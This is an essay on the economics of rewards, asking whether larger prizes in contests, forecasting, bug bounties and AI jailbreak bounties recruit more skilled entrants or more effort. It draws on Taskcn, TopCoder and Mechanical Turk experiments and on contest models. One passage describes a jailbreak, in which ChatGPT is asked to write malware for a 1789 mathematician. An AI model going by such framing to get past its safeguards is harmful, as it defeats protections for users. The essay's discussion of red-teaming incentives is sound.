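# What level of skill a reward recruits, from forecasting contests to AI evaluation bounties

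## How a reward changes who enters and how hard they work

The size of a reward affects both who takes part and how hard they work. Economists who study pay inside firms have separated these two effects since at least the 1990s, and the distinction also applies to any organisation that offers outsiders money for finding security flaws in software, forecasting political events, or finding failures in AI systems. "Reward" here means any payment that depends on taking part or on results, including prizes and trading profits.

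The distinction matters a good deal when nobody claims a reward. Suppose an AI laboratory offers $25,000 to anyone who can make its model fail in some serious way, and months pass without a winner. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened with that reward, which OpenAI (2026) raised to $50,000 that July. The model may be robust, or the people who could have broken it may have had better-paid things to do and never applied. The laboratory can be somewhat reassured in the first case, but in the second it has learned almost nothing. To tell the cases apart, it needs some idea of how much skill $25,000 attracts.

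Offers like this use terms from computer security. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its failures. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model answers something its safeguards should have blocked. heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* gives the example of asking ChatGPT to write malware for a mathematician living in 1789 who owns modern tools. A universal jailbreak gets past the safeguards on every question in a test set, whereas a trick like this one may work for only some requests. A bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a specified kind of flaw or result, and an AI evaluation bounty rewards outsiders for finding a failure in an AI system or building a test of such a system. OpenAI also runs a public Safety Bug Bounty, which covers risks of abuse and harm that are not ordinary security vulnerabilities.

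### Two explanations for the same improvement

The standard example is Safelite, an American company whose fitters drove out to customers with broken car windscreens. In the mid-1990s, it switched from hourly pay to pay per windscreen. *Personnel Economics* (Lazear and Shaw, 2007) describes average output rising from two windscreens a day to three.

Better pay can raise the fitters' average output by making the same people work harder or by changing who does the job. In an imaginary depot, ten fitters each install two a day. After the change, the same ten might push themselves to three a day, for a total of thirty. The whole gain would then be an incentive effect, the part of a reward's effect that comes from the same people working harder or better. Alternatively, five might leave and be replaced by newcomers who could always install four a day, while the five who stayed carry on at two.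 The total would again be thirty, but the whole gain would be a sorting effect, the part that comes from changing who enters. The average is three in both cases, so it can't show which effect occurred.

Records on individual workers can separate the effect of effort from that of selection. In the best-known case in the field, a change of pay at one firm, Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996) put the total productivity gain at about 36%. It attributed more than half of the gain to the average worker producing more, and the rest to keeping and hiring better fitters. The version Lazear published in 2000 raised the total to 44%. Later accounts divide the gain differently. Naked Capitalism's *Edward Lazear* (2021) attributes about half to effort and half to selection, whereas Hoffman and Stanton (2025), in *People, Practices, and Productivity*, call the gain "largely driven by sorting".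 An even split, which is also roughly what Lazear and Shaw report, seems the safest reading.

Why were the better fitters missing to begin with? The answer lies in the outside option, meaning what someone could earn or enjoy by spending the same hours elsewhere. Lazear's 1996 paper has a simple model of this. A firm pays a wage W to everyone who reaches a minimum output e₀. Producing that much costs a worker C(e₀)/A in effort, where A is ability, so the same job is less of a strain for an able person. Someone prefers this job to the alternatives when

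W − C(e₀)/A ≥ R(A)

where R(A) is what a person of ability A would gain elsewhere, after allowing for effort there too. The wage W is the same for everybody, but R(A) rises with ability, because other employers may pay extra for talent. A flat wage therefore attracts a band of ability with a ceiling as well as a floor. People below the floor find the work too hard for the money, and people above the ceiling have somewhere better to be. When the firm adds a piece rate on top of the old wage as a guarantee, the ceiling can rise while the floor stays put, provided that some workers still fall back on the guarantee.

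The share of an improvement that comes from sorting varies a lot between settings. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021), in *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*, separated sorting from the incentive effect in Rwandan primary schools. They randomly assigned local labour markets to have teaching jobs advertised with either performance pay or a fixed wage. After recruitment, they randomly assigned schools to one of the two contracts, so some teachers who had applied for a fixed wage received performance pay and vice versa. Comparing teachers who answered the same advertisement but received different pay isolates the incentive effect. By the second year, this effect was 0.16 standard deviations of pupil learning, out of a total of 0.20 once selection was included, so most of the gain came from effort. Hoffman and Stanton point out that pay did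 not vary within a district, so a teacher who wanted the other contract might have had to move or commute, which may have reduced sorting.

A sales call centre in Hoffman and Stanton's review cut commissions in one of its six divisions, enough to lower average pay there by a predicted 7%. Reported effort hardly changed, and the weaker sellers stayed. But the best sellers left in large numbers, and the firm lost more revenue from their departure than it saved on pay, a loss that would not have shown up in a measure of how hard the remaining staff worked.

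The two effects can also be linked. In an experiment at a chain of private schools in Pakistan, which Hoffman and Stanton also describe, performance pay improved pupils' results by 0.09 standard deviations when their teachers had wanted it and by 0.01 when their teachers had preferred a fixed raise. The people performance pay attracts are therefore partly those who respond to it, so a sponsor who measured the response among volunteers would overestimate its effect on everyone else.

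It is harder to separate a reward's effect on who enters from its effect on how hard they work outside firms, where nobody has records on the people who stayed away. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that security researchers who joined Google's bounty programme after a large rise in rewards were more productive than those who joined before it. The later group may have been more skilled, or similar people trying harder, or experts drawn away from rival programmes by the money. Wang and colleagues say their data cannot fully separate these explanations.

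### Who bears the risk of unpaid work

Entrants consider both the size of a reward and how certain they are to get it. Five ways of paying recur in the evidence on rewards and skill, and they differ in who bears the risk.

| Way of paying | When the money comes | Who bears the risk of unpaid work |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | After a valid find, sometimes only for the first one | The entrant |
| Contest | After judging, to the best-ranked entrants | Every entrant, since most will not place |
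| Flat honorarium | For taking part, whatever the result | The sponsor |
| Market profit | When a trader's position gains value | The trader, who can lose the stake as well as the hours |
| Salary | At regular intervals | The employer |

The risk can be severe. Someone with a 5% chance of claiming a $25,000 bounty after 100 hours of work can expect $12.50 an hour on average, and will most likely get nothing. A student who enjoys the puzzle might accept that. A senior security engineer with paying clients probably would not, unless the engineer's own chance of success were far higher. (These figures are only for illustration, but they show why the headline sum is a poor guide to what an entrant stands to earn.)

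In a contest, everyone does the work but only the top entrants get paid. *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays their bid but only one wins the prize. The paper studied Taskcn, a Chinese site where requesters post tasks with a reward and users submit solutions. About three-quarters of the tasks had a single winner, who received 80% of the reward while the site kept the rest. By August 2010, about 8% of the site's nearly 2.9 million registered users had ever won anything, though many of the others may never have entered.

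A contest normally pays somebody, even if every entrant is mediocre, because winning depends on rank, whereas a bounty has a fixed bar and may never pay. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for breaking models from leading AI companies. The winners will be the best of those who entered, but better red teamers may have stayed out.

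Hoffman and Stanton describe a trade-off: a fixed wage may motivate workers only weakly, while payment by output exposes them to luck they cannot control. Lazear and Rosen (1981), who founded the economic theory of contests, noted that payment by rank also changes the kind of risk workers face. *Performance Pay and Multidimensional Sorting* (2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects chose between a fixed payment and a variable one, which might be a piece rate, a tournament or a share of joint revenue. Output was higher under variable pay, largely because more productive people chose it. But the schemes also attracted people with different attitudes to risk and different opinions of their own ability, according to a summary in the Innovation Growth Lab's catalogue of trials. A large, uncertain prize will therefore tend to attract risk-takers and overconfident people as well as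 skilled ones.

### How each field measures skill

None of this helps much without a measure of the entrants' skill, and the fields that use rewards don't share one. For software bugs, the usual approach is to grade the bug itself. Google's reviewers assign a tier based on the affected system, with Tier 0 for systems whose failure would have global impact. They separately grade the severity of the attack and mark some reports as exceptional in quality, which Wang and colleagues call "high merit". Because a mediocre researcher can stumble on a serious bug, Wang and colleagues also count how many bugs each newcomer finds in the first six months.

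Forecasting has the most exact measure. The Brier score takes the probability that a forecaster gave, compares it with what happened, and squares the gap. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, write it for a yes-or-no question as

2 × (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 80% scores 2 × (0.8 − 1)² = 0.08 if the event happens, and 1.28 if it does not. Lower is better: 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Saying 50% earns 0.5 regardless of the outcome.

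One good score is weak evidence of skill, since a forecaster who says 100% to everything will sometimes get a perfect score of 0. Atanasov and Himmelstein define forecasting skill as consistently strong performance over many questions. When time and money allow, they recommend asking a hundred or more questions and then picking the top 2% of forecasters. Researchers often adjust for difficulty by comparing each forecaster with the others who answered the same question. This is sensible, but the score then depends on who else answered, so someone who ranks at the top of a weak field may be ordinary among better forecasters.

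In prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs, the measure of skill is earnings. Here too a single big win could be luck (or just a big stake), so profit that persists across many trades is better evidence. Atanasov and Himmelstein warn against equating expertise, which a CV can show, with skill, which only scored performance can show. How closely the two go together has to be checked in each case, in forecasting and elsewhere, so a bounty that attracts people with doctorates may not have attracted people who are good at the task.

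Attacks on AI models are measured by whether they work and on how many requests. This ranks attackers well when some succeed. But if only a universal jailbreak counts and no one produces one, every entrant scores zero, and the sponsor has to find out some other way whether the entrants included world-class attackers or were just a few curious beginners.

### Why large prizes and skilled winners go together anyway

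Even with a measure of skill, comparing the size of past rewards with the skill of the people who won them wouldn't show whether money attracts skilled entrants. Larger rewards probably did go to more skilled people, but this would be true even if money had never attracted an extra entrant, because sponsors put larger prizes on harder tasks.

Liu and colleagues report that the average reward on Taskcn was 460 yuan for building a website and 385 for graphic design, compared with 170 for suggesting a name or slogan and 137 for a translation. The better-paid categories demanded more expertise. In an earlier study of the site, human coders judged the skill required for 157 randomly chosen tasks, and the required skill rose with the reward. Prizes and skill would still rise together if every user ignored the money and did whatever they knew how to do, because web designers would win the 460-yuan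 prizes and people good at slogans would win the 170-yuan ones.

AI and security bounties have the same structure. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical security findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Whoever collects the top payout will almost certainly be very good, since an ordinary hacker is unlikely to have such a finding. But OpenAI can't tell from this whether a smaller sum would have attracted the same person.

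Pay comparisons between professions mislead for similar reasons. In Lazear and Shaw's example, hedge fund managers earn more than commercial bankers and receive a larger share of their pay for performance. A personnel manager might infer that performance pay makes people productive and introduce it at a bank, with disappointing results, because the two jobs make different demands and attract different people.

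Task difficulty can also hide the effect of a reward. Fewer people are able to attempt harder tasks, so a large prize may attract few entrants even if it draws in everyone it could. In the historical Taskcn data, the size of a reward correlated only weakly with the number of submissions. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they posted tasks of similar difficulty and varied the reward, and the higher reward brought in more submissions and better ones.

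## What economic theory predicts about prize size and skill

Economic theory gives good reason to expect a larger prize to attract more entrants, as it did in the Taskcn experiment. It is less clear that those entrants will be more skilled, because that depends on how quickly people's other opportunities improve with skill.

The simplest place to start is one person deciding whether to take part. Suppose this person cares about average earnings and doesn't mind risk. They enter if

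(chance of winning × prize) + non-cash value ≥ hours spent × value of an hour elsewhere

The non-cash value covers interest, reputation, practice and anything else they get from the work. The right-hand side is the outside option, priced by the hour. Rearranging gives the smallest prize that will attract them:

threshold = (hours × value of an hour − non-cash value) / chance of winning

An expert who needs 40 hours, could earn $150 an hour from clients, and has a 30% chance of winning would give up $6,000 of paid work, so the prize must be at least $20,000 for the expert to enter for money alone. If the work is also worth $3,000 to the expert in interest or reputation, the expected winnings only have to cover the other $3,000, and a $10,000 prize is enough. A novice who would spend ten spare hours, each worth $15, for a 1% chance of winning needs a $15,000 prize to enter for money alone.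 But if the novice finds the work fun enough to value it at $150, the novice will enter for any prize, or for none.

A sponsor who offered these people $5,000 would attract only the novices who enjoy the task. At $10,000, the experts who find it interesting would join too. Novices who want the money would join at $15,000, and experts who want the money would join only at $20,000. So average skill can fall as the prize increases, and then rise again.

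The money-minded expert needs a larger prize to enter than the novice does because the expert's time costs 40 times as much, while the expert's chance of winning is only 30 times as good. If the task were so hard that the novice's chance was 0.1%, the novice would need $150,000 and the expert would enter for less. In general, a larger prize attracts people with more skill when the cost of their time rises proportionally faster with skill than their chance of winning does.

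The expert's chance of winning also depends on who else enters. If new rivals cut it from 30% to 20%, the smallest prize that would attract the expert for money alone rises from $20,000 to $30,000, and at 10% it reaches $60,000. A sponsor who raises the prize to attract this expert may therefore attract enough other people to deter the expert. But ten novices with a 1% chance each can reduce everyone else's combined chance by at most ten percentage points, while a single rival expert might reduce it by more.

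With a bounty, there may also be nothing to find. Suppose the expert's 30% chance of success applies only if the system has a flaw, and the expert thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. The overall chance is then 15% and the threshold is $40,000. Recruiting the same expert therefore takes a larger prize when the system has a better reputation for robustness. For bug bounties, *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes planting artificial bugs in the system so that searchers have something to find.

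### Why participation rises slowly with the prize

Theories of contests differ in how they turn effort into a chance of winning. Liu and colleagues set out a formula that covers the main versions:

chance that entrant i wins = qᵢʳ / (q₁ʳ + q₂ʳ + … + qₙʳ)

Here q is the quality of an entry and r is how sharply the judging separates good entries from slightly better ones. With r = 1, doubling an entry's quality doubles its odds against any given rival. In an all-pay auction r is infinite, so the best entry always wins, and quality depends on effort and not on luck.

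Ghosh and McAfee (2012), in *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*, work out how many people enter such a contest when all of them are equally able and any of them can stay away. Even the worst possible entry costs something, say c, because the entrant has to read and understand the task. A person who submits the worst possible entry wins only if nobody else turns up. In a winner-take-all contest where some people stay away, this person must just break even. With a prize A and n potential entrants who each enter with probability p, that means

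A × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c

The expected number of entrants, np, approaches the natural logarithm of A/c as the pool grows. If c is $100, a $1,000 prize attracts about 2.3 people on average, a $10,000 prize about 4.6 and a $100,000 prize about 6.9. Each tenfold increase in the prize adds only about 2.3 people because every entrant makes the contest less attractive to the next.

*Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions* (DiPalantino and Vojnovic, 2009) models users choosing among many contests with different rewards, and finds that participation grows logarithmically with the reward. The model fitted data from the crowdsourcing site Taskcn better for more experienced users, perhaps because beginners are more likely to enter for reasons it leaves out, such as fun or practice.

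*Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) models a contest in which people differ in expertise but face the same entry cost and have equally good alternatives. Only people above a certain level of expertise enter, and that level falls as the prize rises. With 100 potential entrants and an entry cost of $100, the paper's formula implies that a $1,000 prize attracts the top 2.3% and a $10,000 prize the top 4.5%. The larger prize lowers the average expertise of entrants because the people it adds are less expert than those who would have entered for the smaller one.

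### Experts, beginners and attackers

The prediction reverses if skilled people have better alternatives. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model a bug bounty in which three groups search the same software. Expert hackers can find severe flaws and report them to the vendor, while non-experts can find only minor ones, which is a simplified version of the split between professional bug hunters and people who come across bugs incidentally. Attackers look for severe flaws to exploit. The vendor announces one bounty for severe flaws and another for minor ones, and then everyone decides how hard to search. Only the first person to find a flaw gains from it.

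When experts concentrate on severe flaws, each one's search effort is

effort = K × (bounty + reputation) / (c × (n + m))

where K is the probability that a severe flaw remains in the software, c is how costly the search is, n is the number of experts and m the number of attackers. Doubling the combined reward doubles each expert's effort, and doubling the number of rivals halves it. Reputation works just like cash here, since an expert gets either only by being first. It follows that a vendor can replace some of the money with public credit or a leaderboard: an extra dollar's worth of reputation lowers the vendor's best bounty by 50 cents.

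The main version of the model fixes the number of experts, so a higher bounty has only an incentive effect. In an extension, Gal-Or and colleagues let experts differ in skill and give the more skilled ones better outside options. A higher bounty then also has a sorting effect, because it draws in more skilled people. The disagreement with Terwiesch and Xu is over whether more skilled people have better alternatives, which depends on the group. That assumption seems the more realistic one for senior security engineers with paying clients, but it may not be for students who all have roughly the same part-time jobs available.

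Gal-Or and colleagues also conclude that a vendor should always invite fewer experts to a private programme than there are attackers. In practice, the best number is about half as many, or roughly five experts against ten attackers and 50 against 100. Each additional expert lowers the others' chance of being first, so they search less.

### When a larger crowd helps

Whether this loss of effort matters depends on the task. Terwiesch and Xu distinguish projects that expertise decides from projects that people solve by trial and error. Adapting a known industrial process to a new site is an expertise project, in which a solver's result depends on knowledge and effort, with no luck. Finding a pill that reduces grey hair is a trial-and-error project. Nobody can tell what will work without testing it, and a solver submits the best result from many tests. (There is also a category for design work,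 where the uncertainty lies in the sponsor's taste.)

In a trial-and-error contest, each of n solvers runs

A × (n − 1) / (n² × cost of a test)

tests, where A is the prize. With a $10,000 prize and tests that cost $10 each, two solvers run 250 tests apiece, or 500 altogether. Ten solvers run only 90 apiece, but that makes 900 altogether. A sponsor who cares only about the best result doesn't mind who finds it, so a larger crowd always helps.

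Open entry helps less reliably when expertise decides the outcome. A newcomer who knows less than the people already competing adds nothing to the best result and may discourage them. Terwiesch and Xu concluded that open entry is still worthwhile if people's expertise varies enough, because a larger crowd is more likely to include someone exceptional. Körpeoğlu and Cho, in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, found a mistake in the derivation, which had every solver working less as the field grew. In the corrected version, the most able solvers may work harder because the runner-up they have to beat is likely to be better. Open entry is therefore the best choice in more cases than the original paper suggested.

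The available evidence broadly supports the correction. *Performance Responses To Competition Across Skill-Levels In Rank Order Tournaments*, by Lakhani, Boudreau and Menietti, found that most contestants perform worse when competition increases, while the most skilled perform better. Liu and colleagues review earlier research on TopCoder, a site that runs programming contests, which found that more competitors lowered the average quality of solutions to easier tasks and raised it for challenging ones. Contestants are also known to reduce their effort against opponents of much higher ability, a tendency that *Motives, Gender, and Experience* (2025) studies using data from the same site. One famous entrant could therefore discourage the others more than a dozen unknown ones would.

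Jailbreaking an AI model probably combines both kinds of task. Anyone can try hundreds of phrasings, which favours a large crowd, but a universal jailbreak may require knowledge that few people in the crowd have.

### Charging people to enter, or paying them

Ghosh and McAfee show that a sponsor who moves money from the winner's prize into small payments for everyone who takes part, in order to attract more entrants, does not improve the expected quality of the best entry. More people enter, but the top prize is smaller and they aim lower. Charging a small entry fee and adding it to the winner's prize can improve the expected quality of the best entry, because the remaining entrants aim high enough to make up for their smaller number. The proof assumes that each further step in quality does not raise the cost by a growing percentage, which is true of many common cost functions.

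The assumption that everyone is equally able is more restrictive, because it means a subsidy can only attract more entrants of the same skill. In the worked example above, a guaranteed $3,000 would lower the money-minded expert's threshold from $20,000 to $10,000, but the same offer, if open to everyone, would also attract every novice whose ten hours are worth $150. The result is a good argument against paying every entrant, but it has little bearing on paying experts whom the sponsor has already picked out.

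It also depends on the absence of luck. Terwiesch and Xu find that the best entry fee is zero for design and trial-and-error projects when only the top result counts. In their model, each additional entrant brings another chance of an unusually good result, and a fee would deter some entrants. They suggest that a sponsor might even gain by covering part of entrants' fixed costs.

Bug-bounty platforms have recently begun to add barriers to entry, mostly in response to large numbers of poor AI-generated reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes several. Cantina requires a deposit with each submission and keeps it if the report is spam. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they have earned a payment. Other programmes require a working demonstration of every bug, which takes time to produce.

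Oyama and colleagues add an entry cost to the model by Gal-Or and colleagues and let experts decide whether to take part. In their main example, which uses illustrative numbers, raising this cost by 36% cuts the number of experts taking part from about 26 to 9. Those who remain search harder and win more often, so the platform's figures for each researcher improve. But total effort falls, and attackers find more of the severe flaws first. Whether the vendor gains overall depends on how much it saves by checking fewer reports. The model shows that a cost aimed at spammers can also deter experts, but it contains no worthless reports, so it leaves out the main benefit platforms seek from such a cost.

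### One prize or several

In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2001), Moldovanu and Sela studied how to divide a fixed sum among contestants of different ability when the sponsor wants the most total effort. A single prize is best if each extra unit of effort is no harder to supply than the last. If extra effort becomes steadily harder to supply, several prizes can be better.

Splitting a prize also changes who benefits from entering. Suppose the expert from the worked example has a 30% chance of coming first and a 20% chance of coming second. A single $20,000 prize is worth $6,000 on average, just enough for the expert to enter. Two $10,000 prizes are worth only $5,000, so the expert stays out. For a novice with a 1% chance of coming first and a 2% chance of coming second, the split raises average winnings from $200 to $300. An equal split helps anyone who is more likely to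 come second than first, and those will mostly be weaker entrants.

Terwiesch and Xu give a similar reason why one prize suits highly skilled solvers and several suit the rest. A single prize is always better except in expertise projects, where the better choice depends on how skill is spread among the solvers. In *Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023) consider people of differing ability who search for a single object. One prize gives the best chance that somebody finds it, but isn't always best for the organiser.

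Most of these models assume that entrants are indifferent to risk, so they don't account for how large, uncertain prizes attract risk-takers. Top-heavy prizes can also change what people submit, for example by encouraging extreme predictions in forecasting contests.

### When pay displaces other motives

So far, this section has treated the non-cash value as the same whatever the prize. Some psychologists and economists argue that payment can reduce it, an effect they call crowding out. The best-known early version comes from Richard Titmuss, a British social policy researcher, who argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying blood donors discourages people who would have given freely.

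Under the entry condition, a small reward could be worse than none. Suppose an expert values the enjoyment of spending 40 hours finding flaws at $6,500. The expert's time is worth $6,000, so the expert does the work unpaid. The company then offers a $1,000 bounty, which makes the work feel like a badly paid job and cuts its non-cash value to $5,000. With a 30% chance of success, the bounty adds only $300 on average, for a total of $5,300, so the expert stops. The company would now have to offer about $3,300 to bring the expert back.

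A fall in participation after a sponsor introduces or raises a reward is stronger evidence of crowding out than a weak response to money. Oyama and colleagues cite research on the bounty platform HackerOne which found that larger bounties bring in few additional reports. That research attributes the result to security researchers caring mainly about other things. But people who would take part whatever the reward also respond weakly to a larger one, even if the money doesn't reduce their enjoyment.

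### Predictions that data can test

The logarithmic prediction is one of the easier ones to check, because it only requires counting entrants at different rewards for equally difficult tasks. Comparing the same contestants' records in larger and smaller contests can show whether competition makes them work more or less. A platform could test entry fees and split prizes by varying them across similar contests.

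The most useful test of how prize size affects skill is one that distinguishes the model in which a larger prize lets in weaker people from the model in which it draws in stronger people. The test needs a measure of skill from before the contest, such as a past rating, because the quality of the entries reflects both skill and effort. Its results would apply mainly to people whose alternatives are similar to those of the participants, so a result from students might not carry over to professionals.

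The thresholds are much harder to observe. Someone who reads about a bounty and decides against it leaves no record of how many hours they expected to spend or how likely they thought they were to succeed. An overconfident novice may enter when the true odds would have kept them out, and a cautious expert may stay out when the true odds would have led them to enter. Formulas for the best bounty have a similar problem because they depend on what a flaw is worth to an attacker, and Oyama and colleagues point out that no vendor's records contain that figure.

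## Randomised experiments that varied the reward

The Taskcn experiment is the most direct test of whether a larger prize attracts more skilled people. In June 2009, Liu and colleagues posted 120 translation tasks and 28 programming tasks on Taskcn. They randomly assigned each task a reward of 100 yuan (about $15) or 300 yuan (about $44). The lower reward was the site's median for both kinds of work, and the higher one was at the 90th percentile.

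The translators had to put into English either personal statements by Chinese graduate students or introductions to Chinese companies. The programmers wrote short pieces of code, such as a tool to check how secure a password is. Each task stayed open for a week and had one winner. Liu and colleagues posted every task from a new account, so users couldn't judge the researchers by their past behaviour as clients.

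Users submitted 3,671 translations, but only 533 were valid, meaning the user had neither relied on translation software nor copied someone else's entry. Bilingual students who didn't know what the study was testing scored the valid translations from 1 to 7, and students with programming experience scored the code. In some translation tasks, Liu and colleagues planted a strong early entry to see how other users would react.

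| Average submissions per task | 100 yuan | 300 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, all | 27 | 35 |
| Translation, valid only | 4 | 6 |
| Translation with a strong early entry, all | 25 | 35 |
| Translation with a strong early entry, valid only | 3 | 6 |
| Programming, all | 4 | 6 |
| Programming, valid only | 3 | 5 |

After adjusting for difficulty and posting date, the higher reward brought in about ten more submissions per translation task, of which three were valid. Fewer than one in six submissions to the tasks with the lower reward was valid, so the extra submissions were about twice as likely to be valid.

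The average quality of valid translations also rose by 0.33 points on the seven-point scale. The best translation for each task improved by 0.29 points, although this estimate is less certain. A client who needs only one translation would care mostly about the second figure.

### Better people or more effort

The higher reward could have raised quality by attracting better users (a sorting effect) or by getting the same users to do better work (an incentive effect). Liu and colleagues could tell these apart because 43% of the users who submitted valid work entered more than one task. When they compared each user's submissions only with that user's other submissions, the estimated effect of the reward fell from 0.33 to −0.03. The same people did about equally good work for 100 yuan as for 300, so the gain came from better users choosing the better-paid tasks.

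The margin of error on the second estimate runs from roughly −0.3 to +0.2, so the experiment may have missed a small incentive effect. Any such effect was probably too small to explain the whole gain.

Liu and colleagues scored each user by the quality of their submissions during the experiment, and the users who did valid work on high-reward tasks scored 0.74 points higher on average. It is harder to tell why they did better, because someone who works hard at everything could get the same score as someone with a talent for languages.

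Past winnings are a cleaner measure because users earned them before the experiment began. Taskcn gives a user one credit for every 100 yuan won. In tasks without a planted entry, the median credit of people who did valid work averaged 0.45 at the higher reward and 0.05 at the lower one. This difference is in the same direction but just short of statistical significance, and it was smaller in tasks with a planted entry. Both averages are close to zero because only 42 of the 949 people who entered the translation tasks had ever won as much as 100 yuan, so the larger reward seems to have attracted better amateurs.

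For programming, the higher reward brought in more submissions but did not clearly improve their quality. Valid solutions averaged 3.89 points at 300 yuan and 3.79 at 100, and the best solutions averaged 5.00 and 4.78. With only 14 tasks at each reward, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one for translation.

The two rewards also appeared side by side on the same site. A translator who picked a 300-yuan task over a 100-yuan one might have translated something that week anyway. The experiment therefore shows that a task attracts better translators when it pays more than other tasks on the site, but it can't show what would happen if every client tripled the reward. An AI laboratory that raises its bounty could likewise draw skilled entrants away from another laboratory.

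### What a strong early entry does

Taskcn users could read each other's submissions unless the author had hidden them. In 80 of the translation tasks, Liu and colleagues posed as a user and submitted an excellent translation early. The total number of submissions hardly changed, but each task received about 1.3 fewer valid submissions, and the average quality of valid work fell by 0.62 points. Skilled users tended to stay away, while others kept submitting machine translations.

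Liu and colleagues emphasise this change in who entered, but it can't be the only cause, because the same user's work was also 0.61 points lower in quality in tasks with a planted entry. People who entered anyway seem to have put in less effort, perhaps because they didn't expect to win. Using an account with previous wins for the planted entry made no detectable difference.

This looks like the opposite of what Lakhani, Boudreau and Menietti found on TopCoder, where the most skilled contestants performed better against more rivals. But TopCoder assigned rivals to people who had already entered, whereas a skilled user on Taskcn could pick another task. A strong rival may therefore deter skilled people from entering a contest but improve their performance once they have committed to it.

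Contestants can also use timing to compete. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on TopCoder which found that highly rated contestants register early, which deters others. On Taskcn, experienced users instead submitted valid translations about 17 hours later than inexperienced ones, possibly to avoid showing their work to rivals. Liu and colleagues suggest that sponsors may do better to hide both submissions and entrants' experience.

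### Skill, taste for competition and cash

A second experiment casts some doubt on whether sorting is mainly about skill. Boudreau and Lakhani (2012), in *The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers*, gave 1,040 TopCoder members ten days to write an algorithm for NASA. The algorithm had to choose the contents of a space mission's medical kit, weighing the kit's mass and volume against the risk of a medical evacuation.

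Boudreau and Lakhani ranked all participants by their skill ratings from past contests and paired them off from the top, so that the two members of each pair were about equally skilled. They then asked one randomly chosen member of each pair whether they would rather compete alone or join a team of five. The other member worked under the same arrangement without being asked.

Participants worked in online rooms of 20 people. Some rooms had $1,000 in prizes and others had none. In the individual contests, the room prizes went to the top five, with $500 for first place. Everyone also competed for a separate $1,000 award and a chance to watch a Space Shuttle launch. Nobody knew in advance whether their room would have a prize, so the room prizes could only affect how hard people worked.

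In the individual contests, people who had chosen to compete worked an average of 14.9 hours, against 6.6 for equally skilled people who had not been asked to choose. The room prize added about nine hours. In the team rooms, the prize added about ten hours, while getting one's preferred arrangement added fewer than three. The hours were self-reported, but the number of submissions showed a similar pattern in the individual contests.

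Nine extra hours from each of 20 people is about 180 hours, so the sponsor paid roughly $5.50 per extra hour. Software developers would rarely accept that as a wage. The rate was this low because 15 people in each of these rooms were paid nothing for their work.

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *High Incentives, Sorting on Skills*, examined the individual contests more closely and scored the quality of the solutions. Participants who had chosen to compete performed about twice as well as equally skilled participants who had not been asked whether they wanted to compete, entirely because they worked more hours. The cash prize had about as large an effect. According to the summary in the Innovation Growth Lab's catalogue, sorting by skill improved performance by only 5%, and only when there was a cash prize.

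So the better users on Taskcn may have been people who like contests and work hard at them, as much as people with more ability. But the 5% figure comes from a pool of elite programmers, among whom differences in skill may matter less than the difference between a professional and a beginner. Participants also sorted themselves by choosing between two ways of working, not in response to a larger prize.

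In a paper summarised by The Living Library, Boudreau, Lakhani and three other researchers also found that cash increased effort among 260 people randomly assigned to 52 teams. The team sizes and ten-day deadline match those of the NASA contest, so this may be a further analysis of the same event rather than independent support.

### When the same person does better work for more money

Cash made TopCoder members work much harder, but tripling the reward had no measurable effect when the same translators on Taskcn were compared at both levels. One reason may be that the TopCoder experiment compared a room prize with no prize, whereas every Taskcn task paid something. The tasks also differ in how much extra hours help. A programmer can keep improving an algorithm for days, but a translator who has finished a careful draft may have little left to fix.

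The best evidence comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for small payments. In a 2009 experiment, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that higher pay led workers to complete more tasks but not to do them better. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money did not motivate them more.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tried to explain why studies of this kind disagreed. They paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article that contained 20 planted spelling mistakes. Workers learned about any bonus only after accepting the task, so the bonus couldn't change who took part. Some were offered an extra $1 if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and some were promised the $1 however many they found.

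Both groups found about 1.3 more mistakes than workers without a bonus. The conditional bonus cost less, with an average total of 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50.

A client on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work, which denies the worker payment and damages their record. Ho and colleagues think that workers therefore treat all pay as partly conditional on quality, so even the unconditional dollar would give them a reason to try harder. When they told some workers that finding one mistake would guarantee the basic payment, those without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes.

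A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, while bonuses of 50 cents and $1 produced better work, with diminishing returns. Bonuses that required workers to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found seemed to work about equally well. Requiring 100% brought no clear improvement, possibly because some workers gave up. A bounty that pays only for complete success may discourage people in the same way.

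These results help reconcile the earlier studies. One offered a bonus of only 3 cents on top of 30, which was probably too little for workers to care about. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) reported that the size of a bonus affected neither quality nor effort. But every group in that experiment was offered a bonus, ranging from 4 to 32 cents on a base payment of 1 cent, so even the smallest may have been enough to get workers' full effort.

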